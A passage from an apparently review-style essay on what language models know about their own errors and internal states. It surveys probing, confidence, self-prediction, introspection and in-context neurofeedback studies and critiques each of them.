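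The paper concludes that the model has good information about its errors but fails to use it when stating its confidence. That may be too strong, because the two probes read activations from different prompts, and perpendicular probes can still give similar readings if the activations along both directions rise and fall together. The paper also compares the directions more simply, by subtracting average activations for low confidence or accuracy from those for high confidence or accuracy. By this measure, the directions were weakly aligned (up to 0.26) when the model only rated its confidence, but strongly opposed (down to −0.63) when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response. The gap therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for the rating.

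### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much factual knowledge a model holds but doesn't express. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated how often a score ranked the right answer higher:

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

K was calculated from external scores, which use only token probabilities, and from an internal score, which comes from a probe on the activations for the question and answer. A model is defined as having hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

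One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "true" when checking it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
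| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would answer "BMW" about 76% of the time, although the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones. The probe can rank a right answer above the wrong ones and still assign it a low probability. It gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right.

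Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. Its advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

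Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, while the external scores had no such training, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the training itself. They also tried only three external scores, and a better one might narrow the gap. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

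This kind of hidden knowledge is about the world, such as facts about buses and record labels, rather than about the model itself. But it helps explain why probes do well. Once an answer is in the text, the activations contain information about whether it fits the question, and the model may not have used that information when it chose the answer.

### Recognising a name

A model's activations contain some information about likely errors before it answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this information with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong.

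Across all four categories, one feature was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature. Steering with the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Steering with the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

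Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, yet the same features affected when the assistant declined to answer. Assistant training may therefore have made use of an existing recognition mechanism. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also very strong, with added vectors about twice as large as the activations.

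In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how features like these connect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. If the question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress this default, and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't suppress it, so the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model named a sport for Batkin.

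This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. The researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline. The model gave a confident wrong answer at least partly because the name was familiar.

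The Anthropic study examined a few cases closely, and the features it identified explain only part of the behaviour. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) also found a gap between recognising a name and knowing facts about it, in the Bielik family of Polish language models. Simple statistics of the activations separated familiar from unfamiliar names with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 at every model size, but didn't track whether the models knew the facts. The number of familiar athletes about whom the models answered reliably rose from 0 to 19 out of 42 as the models got larger. The models said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers, so they made almost no use of the recognition signal.

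Recognition itself can fail in recent models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of names that the researchers had invented.

### Evidence for an answer

A model might give an answer a high token probability because it has strong evidence for it, or because of an irrelevant preference, such as a habit of choosing option A. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They used statistical decision confidence, a theory from neuroscience that defines confidence as the probability that a choice is right given the decision-maker's internal evidence.

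As in signal detection theory, the evidence for a choice between two answers is a single number. Researchers call it the latent decision variable, d, because they can't observe it directly:

d = evidence in the stimulus + noise

The cut-off between the two answers is zero, and confidence again depends on the distance from it. Here, the researcher sets the strength of the evidence.

The theory makes a surprising prediction about errors. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. We can then calculate the average distance of d from zero for right and wrong choices:

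| Evidence for the right answer | Choices that are right | Average distance when right | Average distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises for right choices and falls for wrong ones. It falls for wrong ones because strong evidence leads to an error only when unusually large noise pushes d past zero, and the noise usually pushes d only a little way past. Plotted against evidence strength, confidence for right and wrong choices forms two diverging lines, which researchers call a "folded X". A signal could predict correctness quite well without producing this pattern.

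Kumaran and colleagues measured the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A model produces the same logits every time for the same picture, so it has no noise of its own. The researchers therefore made many pictures with equally strong evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the positions of objects.

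Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 judged which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was round. For Qwen on the contrast task, the size of the logit difference rose by 8.08 per unit of evidence when the answer was right and fell by 1.11 when it was wrong. This folded X appeared in every combination of model and task that the researchers analysed, except that the line for Gemma 3's errors on the contrast task was flat. They left out Gemma 4's results on circle size because the model did little better than chance.

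The pattern also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 judged which of two cities had more people. Qwen got only 61.8% of these questions right, and the true population ratio poorly predicted its individual choices. But among pairs with similar ratios, Qwen was more likely to be right when its logit difference was larger. The logits therefore carried information about the particular choice, beyond the comparison's general difficulty.

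The folded X disappeared when Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes, such as whether two groups contained the same number of objects. Larger logit differences still predicted right answers after the researchers accounted for blur. But for wrong answers, the difference stayed roughly flat as the picture got clearer, or rose when Qwen counted objects. Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what d should be. This is reasonable, but it means the theory has so far passed only on tasks simple enough for researchers to specify the evidence in advance. Even on those tasks, the folded X can't show whether the logits represent a probability of being right or just the strength of the evidence.

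Good information about errors also doesn't guarantee good decisions. On the contrast task, the researchers told a model to withdraw any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It kept only 12.3% of its answers, and 99.95% of those were right. The paper calls this near-optimal, and the model did keep its safest answers. But 91.2% of the answers it withdrew were also right, so it should have kept far more of them.

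### When the model works out its rating

A model could work out its stated confidence when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it could evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

In their prompt, a line break follows the answer. The instructions for rating confidence come next, and a colon marks where the model writes its rating. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating. If they nevertheless influence the rating, the model must have computed something relevant before the request. The researchers changed the activations in several ways:

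- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.
- Replacing the answer's activations with averages reduced confidence to the lowest level. Restoring only the original activations at the line break recovered part of it.
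- Moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts went beyond the disruption caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence.
- Preventing the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

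These results support the idea that a stored evaluation is at least one important source of the model's confidence. The blocking test is the weakest evidence, because 21% isn't far above 10% and blocking the line break had an effect only with a shortened prompt. The researchers suggest that in the longer prompt, information could travel through the roughly one hundred tokens in between. They found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small, although Magistral also seemed to store information about confidence throughout its written reasoning.

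The stored evaluation contains information beyond token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the position where the model chooses the first word of its answer had no effect on its stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but it could also include a general tendency to express confidence in some kinds of answer, whether or not they are right.

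Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, give some reason to suspect this. They replaced wrong answers from two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the right ones in the prompt before asking for confidence. Confidence rose in some cases but fell sharply in others. They used the cases where it fell to trace inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing the connections they identified eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones in these cases.

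Steering those components reduced Llama's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.57 to 0.02, but most of the improvement may come from lowering every confidence rating. Llama's Brier score after steering was 0.16, the same score a model would get if it were right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama became better at recognising its errors.

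### Correctness or commitment

Stated confidence helps identify errors in some settings. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The model judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. By these figures, discarding the answers it judged incorrect would raise accuracy from about 76% to 82%.

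Among Gemma's wrong answers, the confidence it had stated earlier predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token probability did not (0.48). A probe of the activations at the line break after the answer predicted rejection better, with an AUROC of 0.89 or higher depending on the analysis. The same activations also weakly predicted which errors Gemma would correct on a second attempt (0.61), which stated confidence and token probability did not predict.

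Kumaran and colleagues argue that these results require second-order processing. They reason that in a purely first-order system, confidence is always highest for the chosen answer, so the system has no basis for deciding that it was wrong. This argument doesn't fully hold for open-ended questions. The most probable answer to a trivia question may have only a 30% chance of being right, and a first-order system could reject it for that reason. The AUROC of 0.48 is better evidence, because it shows that token probability can't explain which errors Gemma rejected. But the probe and the ratings were predicting Gemma's own verdict, so they could be reflecting how strongly it tended to stand by an answer.

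Kumaran's two-stage experiment on commitment helps to separate these possibilities, because it compares the same confidence ratings with whether the answer was right and with whether the model later stood by it. The ratings predicted the later decision better, and the activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar difference. The table gives the AUROC of probes that read these activations before the prompt mentioned declining:

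| Where the probe read the activations | Will the model stand by its answer? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Most of the information about the later decision therefore appeared only after the model had answered. Just after the answer, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.01). Answers formed two clusters along the decision direction, and the smaller cluster contained 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% that the model later declined to give.

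This limits how well stated confidence can detect errors. In the four models without reasoning, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence. When Kumaran used both to predict correctness, typically only 2% of the explained variation was unique to the stated ratings. A developer who can see token probabilities would therefore gain little from also asking such a model for a rating. If the developer has only ratings, discarding low-confidence answers will mostly remove those the model would have declined to give if offered the choice. Wrong answers that the model would still have given will tend to remain.

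For reasoning models, however, stated confidence may be the best signal available. Their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, and token probability at the final answer captures little of it.

### Rival accounts or different signals?

Most of these accounts describe different signals. A model can recognise a name before it has a particular answer to evaluate, and its logits can reflect the evidence for an answer even if it later states its confidence badly. In their study of the folded X, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that logits and stated confidence may belong to different levels of processing. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which also used steering to change how often a model declined to answer, similarly found that each measure captured only part of the information in the activations.

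The accounts disagree about what the activations just after an answer represent. Kumaran and colleagues interpreted them as an evaluation of the answer's quality in the study of stored confidence, but as readiness to commit to the answer in a later paper. The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference. On open-ended trivia, Gemma 3's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as token probability did (0.74 against 0.76). Stated confidence did much worse on the harder multiple-choice questions in the later paper. Kumaran led all the studies behind this disagreement, and they mostly used Gemma models, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat them on other models.

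The earlier objection to Kumaran's behavioural results also applies to the activations, which could represent a poor estimate of correctness that still guides the model's decisions. Announcing a large penalty for wrong answers before the question could help to separate the two explanations, because it should make the model less ready to commit without changing its estimate of how likely a given answer is to be right. Researchers could then check whether the penalty changes the activations just after the answer and the stated confidence that follows.

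## Do models know anything about themselves that an outside observer could not work out?

A model's activations contain information about its likely errors, but an outsider might get much of the same information from the question the model is asked. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) looks for privileged access in tasks on activations. Its human example is hunger, which a person can recognise in herself without having to watch her own behaviour.

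The usual test for privileged access compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a second model, trained on the same information about the first, predicts that behaviour. If the first model does better, it may be using information about itself that the second can't get. The comparison is only fair if the two models are about equally good at making predictions in general.

### Predicting their own behaviour

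In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each model to predict a property of its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second character it would write if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether the next number it gave would be even, or whether it would choose the more short-sighted of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

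The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that behaviour. They then tested the predictions on datasets that they had left out of the training. The table shows how often two of the models were right:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predictions by Llama 3.1 70B | Predictions by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
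| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour, so giving it more examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

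The models could have memorised facts about their own behaviour before the experiment. To check this, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, but did not train it to predict the new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model may start to compute its response and then report a property of it, much as a person can give the second letter of the first animal that comes to mind. The person can do this without knowing why she thought of that animal, and a model could likewise pass this test without any insight into how it produces its responses.

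The models failed when the response would be long. When they had to predict the length of their response or the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Self-simulation would also explain this failure, because a model can't compute a whole story before it writes the first word of its prediction.

The advantage also disappeared on a more practical question, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

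### Later tests and the problem of similarity

Attempts to extend this result have had mixed success. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how their responses would change if the prompt were different. Neither model judged claims about itself any better than the other model judged them after training on the same claims.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an advantage with a different design, in which other models predicted a model's behaviour from an explanation. The model's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations by other models did, including stronger ones. The comparison may have favoured reasoning models, because they could draw on reasoning that the other models never saw. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning, also explained their own behaviour better than other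 models did.

A model may predict itself better than another model does just because the other model is very different. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers fine-tuned several models to describe which inputs activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, then had another model score the descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 64, but this rose to 74 after the researchers learned a mapping between the two Llama models' activations.

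However, two models closely related to Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier Llama 3 8B and a version trained to follow instructions, both scored 77. So similar activations seem to matter more than being the same model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the self-prediction results as showing that a model has access to its own learned concepts, without explicit awareness of its own processing.

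### Judgements about language

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled directly for similarity between models. They tested 21 open models, including copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. None of the models had been trained to predict its own behavior.

The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences that differed slightly, usually in a way that made one of them ungrammatical. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences:

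direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

Researchers asked a model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured the probabilities of its possible replies. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's.

The models did well on the grammar task whether measured by their replies or by their probabilities, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of its near-copies or of other models in the same family. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, models had no advantage in predicting themselves. The result was the same when the researchers asked which of two words better continued a text, including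 nonsense texts with no right answer.

A control this strict makes a positive result hard to detect, because when two models give nearly identical probabilities, even perfect self-knowledge would give only a tiny advantage. But the models also showed no advantage over less similar members of their own family, where a larger one was possible. The study doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' results, because their models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning.

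### Predicting which answers are right

If a model's confidence draws on information that outsiders lack, the model should predict its own errors better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. These two figures are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge.

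In their other, more informative comparison, both models could see Llama's answers, and Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether they were right. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the answers. In this setting, knowing the subject was more useful than having written the answer.

Shared abilities could also hide a small amount of self-knowledge. If two models mostly succeed on the same questions, signs that one will succeed also predict that the other will. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with probes that read a model's activations at the end of a question. Their three models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Over all questions, probes on another model's activations mostly predicted a model's success as well as probes on its own did.

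The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On maths problems, they had no advantage. This makes sense if models remember different facts, while any model can estimate a maths problem's difficulty from its text.

The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed favors the wrong prediction. But if activations reflected only a question's general difficulty, we wouldn't expect a consistent advantage. The activations therefore probably contain a little information specific to each model, whether or not the model uses it.

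### Can a model report its own temperature?

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection, the ability to discern one's own internal states. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

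Comșa and Shanahan give two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. They reject this account as an imitation of how human writers describe their work.

The second example concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having one. It was then asked to write a sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW", because the sentence was simple and factual. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "HIGH".

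Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They didn't measure how often such reports are right, and they note that some were wrong.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

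They repeated the temperature test on two GPT and two Gemini models, but asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. Each sentence was about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

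In a second experiment, models judged the sampling temperature used to generate their own and other models' sentences. Models that had just written a sentence were no better at judging its temperature than other models that read it, and neither did better than chance. Accuracy was poor partly because two thirds of the prompts told the model what style to use, but that doesn't explain why the writer had no advantage over the reader.

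I think this shows that Song and colleagues are right about the temperature example, at least if introspection is supposed to provide information we couldn't get by reading the output.

This result is less informative about privileged access in general, because temperature is an unusual thing to ask about. The sampling program applies it after the model's layers have finished their computation, so the model can detect it only through the words the program picks. A model could in principle detect that it keeps getting words it had given a low probability, but these reports seem to have depended on style instead.

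### Confidence across 20 models

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) is the most extensive test of whether stated confidence is specific to each model. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and separately tested whether they could. Most questions came without some helpful material, such as the passage containing the answer.

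Two models can agree about which questions are hard but still reply differently because one says "yes" more readily. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which treats each reply as a hidden continuous signal that either exceeds the model's threshold or doesn't. It estimates how closely two models' hidden signals are related. They then used factor analysis to find how much of the variation in these signals a few shared factors could explain:

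| Benchmark | Variation explained by the first factor | Variation explained by the second factor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 48% | 17% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37% | 18% |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 36% | 31% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 36% | 21% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 25% | 12% |

If 20 models' replies were unrelated, each factor would explain only about 5% of the variance. Moran and Whiting conclude that on factual questions, the models mostly share one sense of difficulty and differ in how readily they say "yes". They treat the programming and maths results as exploratory because those data don't fit the method's assumptions.

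The large shared factor is not by itself evidence against self-knowledge, because models with similar abilities could produce it even if each model's confidence matched its abilities perfectly. If every model said "yes" to exactly the questions it could answer, the factors for confidence would be identical to the factors for performance. On SQuAD, the first factor explained about 68% of the variation in performance, more than it explained for confidence.

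Moran and Whiting's second analysis addresses this by comparing models in pairs. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If each model's confidence reflects its own ability, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to get the question right. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if they match perfectly. The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

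Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. A model that is more accurate overall and says "yes" more often will produce a positive tau without knowing anything about particular questions. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. On MATH, it came from pairing reasoning models with ordinary ones, because the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

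Similar abilities can explain part of this result too. Moran and Whiting also calculated tau after shuffling the questions separately for each model, while keeping each model's confidence paired with its own results. On most benchmarks, the real tau was lower than the shuffled one, which they take to mean that almost all calibration is shared.

But we would expect the real tau to be lower than the shuffled one even if the models had some self-knowledge. Suppose two models each get half the questions right and have the same result on 80% of them. Each outputs "yes" for 70% of the questions it can answer and 30% of those it can't, with independent mistakes. The real tau would be about 0.25 and the shuffled one about 0.37, because shuffling makes the models' results differ more often, so there are more differences for their confidence to predict.

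However, similar abilities don't explain why the real values are so close to zero. If the imaginary models said "yes" to 60% of the questions they could answer and 40% of those they couldn't, tau would still be about 0.12, three times the value for SQuAD. The study is therefore good evidence that these models' yes-or-no replies contain very little information specific to each model. A single reply is a coarse measure, though, and the small model-specific signal that Ashuach and colleagues found in activations could exist without changing the reply.

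### Explaining how they reached an answer

A model might provide more information about how it reached an answer than about whether the answer is right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation behind it. One path through the model estimated the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5. The model combined the two to get 95.

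When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers had seen a different method in its activations. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Anyone who knew how people add could have given the same explanation without access to the model.

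Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training models to make decisions in ways that nobody could guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents. For example, the model had to choose between apartments as Macbeth, who might prefer low ceilings and a noisy street. Each agent gave five attributes random weights from −100 to 100 and chose the option with the higher score:

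score = Σ (weight × value of the attribute)

The models were given 50 choices by each agent but never the weights. In a separate prompt that showed no choices, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They compared its reports with the weights that best explained its own new choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, it was 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like in an apartment can't explain the result.

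Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the agents. This raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers hadn't trained into them.

The experiment shows that a model can describe something it learned only from examples of choices. It doesn't show privileged access in the sense of the comparison test, because an outsider could work out the weights from the same choices, as the researchers did with a standard regression. The model may also have learned facts about Macbeth rather than about itself.

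Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that such reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as the model makes it. They also argue that privileged access wouldn't be enough to establish introspection. Researchers could separate stored knowledge from monitoring by altering how a model weighs the attributes during a single decision, without further training, and checking whether its report changes too.

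## Can models report and control their own activations?

The tests of privileged access described so far compared a model's reports with its behaviour, such as the answers it gives or the apartments it picks. Neurofeedback instead tests whether a model can predict or change a score computed from its activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argued in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* that models can do both, within limits. Researchers have since questioned whether the models in these tests needed any access to their own activations.

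### Neurofeedback in people

*In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a typical neurofeedback experiment with people. Researchers first train a classifier to estimate something from brain activity, such as how much a person likes a face. A participant then sees a face while a scanner or electrodes record her brain activity. The classifier turns her brain's response into a score, and a higher score makes a circle on a screen larger. The researchers ask her to make the circle as large as possible, but they don't tell her what determines its size. Over many trials, she tries different mental strategies and learns which ones work. Afterwards, the researchers check whether her brain activity has changed and whether she now finds neutral faces more attractive.

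In other experiments, people see a frightening picture, such as one of a spider, along with a score for their fear response. They might lower the score by imagining a lovely spider. The picture stays the same from trial to trial, so a change in the score has to come from something they do in their heads. People and other animals have even learned to control single neurons.

These experiments usually last hours or days, which gives the connections between neurons time to change. The experiments on language models leave the weights fixed, so a model can learn only from its prompt.

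### Turning activations into labels

Ji-An and colleagues used 1,200 first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. They ran each sentence through a model, took the activations from one layer, and averaged them over the sentence's tokens. They then measured how far this average lay along a chosen direction:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

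Here the h values are the averaged activations and the w values define the direction. Suppose a layer had only two activations. If they averaged 2 and 1 for some sentence and the direction was (0.6, 0.8), the score would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A sentence gets the label 1 if its score is above the median and 0 if it is below, so the two labels are about equally common.

The model sees a series of sentences with their labels. The prompt describes the label as a score for "the activation of your brain" but doesn't say which direction it comes from. The model then does one of three tasks:

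- In the reporting task, it predicts the label of a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it has to imitate label 0 or label 1, and it writes its own sentence.
- In the implicit control task, it gets the same instruction, but the researchers supply a randomly chosen sentence as its reply.

Ji-An and colleagues used two kinds of direction. They found the first with logistic regression, which looks for the direction that best separates moral sentences from immoral ones, so its meaning is clear. They computed the second, principal components, without using any information about morality. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence. Each later component is at right angles to all the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. By the 512th component, very little variation is left. Most components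 overlapped little or not at all with the morality direction and had no obvious meaning.

To measure control, the researchers compared the scores when the model was imitating label 1 with the scores when it was imitating label 0. They used Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (average score for label 1 − average score for label 0) / standard deviation within each group

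If d is 0, the instruction made no difference on average. If the scores follow bell curves and d is 0.5, a random score from the first group is higher than a random score from the second 64% of the time. If d is 2, it is higher 92% of the time. The researchers also swapped the two labels in half of the runs, so a model couldn't succeed just because it reacted differently to the digits 0 and 1.

### Which directions models could report and control

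In the reporting task, Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as the number of examples increased. It learned the morality direction fastest and predicted it best. It also predicted early principal components better than later ones, so a direction's meaning and the variance it explains both seem to matter. Accuracy also differed between layers, which neither factor fully explained. A simple classifier that read the activations directly did much better than the model, so the activations contained more information about the labels than the model used.

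The explicit control results were similar. The effect grew with the number of examples in the prompt, up to the maximum of 256. It was largest for the morality direction and generally larger for early components than for late ones. It tended to be larger in deeper layers and bigger models, and Llama models showed more control than Qwen 2.5 models of similar size. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes shifted its scores along the morality direction beyond their usual range.

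In the implicit control task, the pattern was much the same, but the effects were far smaller and close to zero in early layers. Much of the explicit control therefore seems to have come from the models choosing their words.

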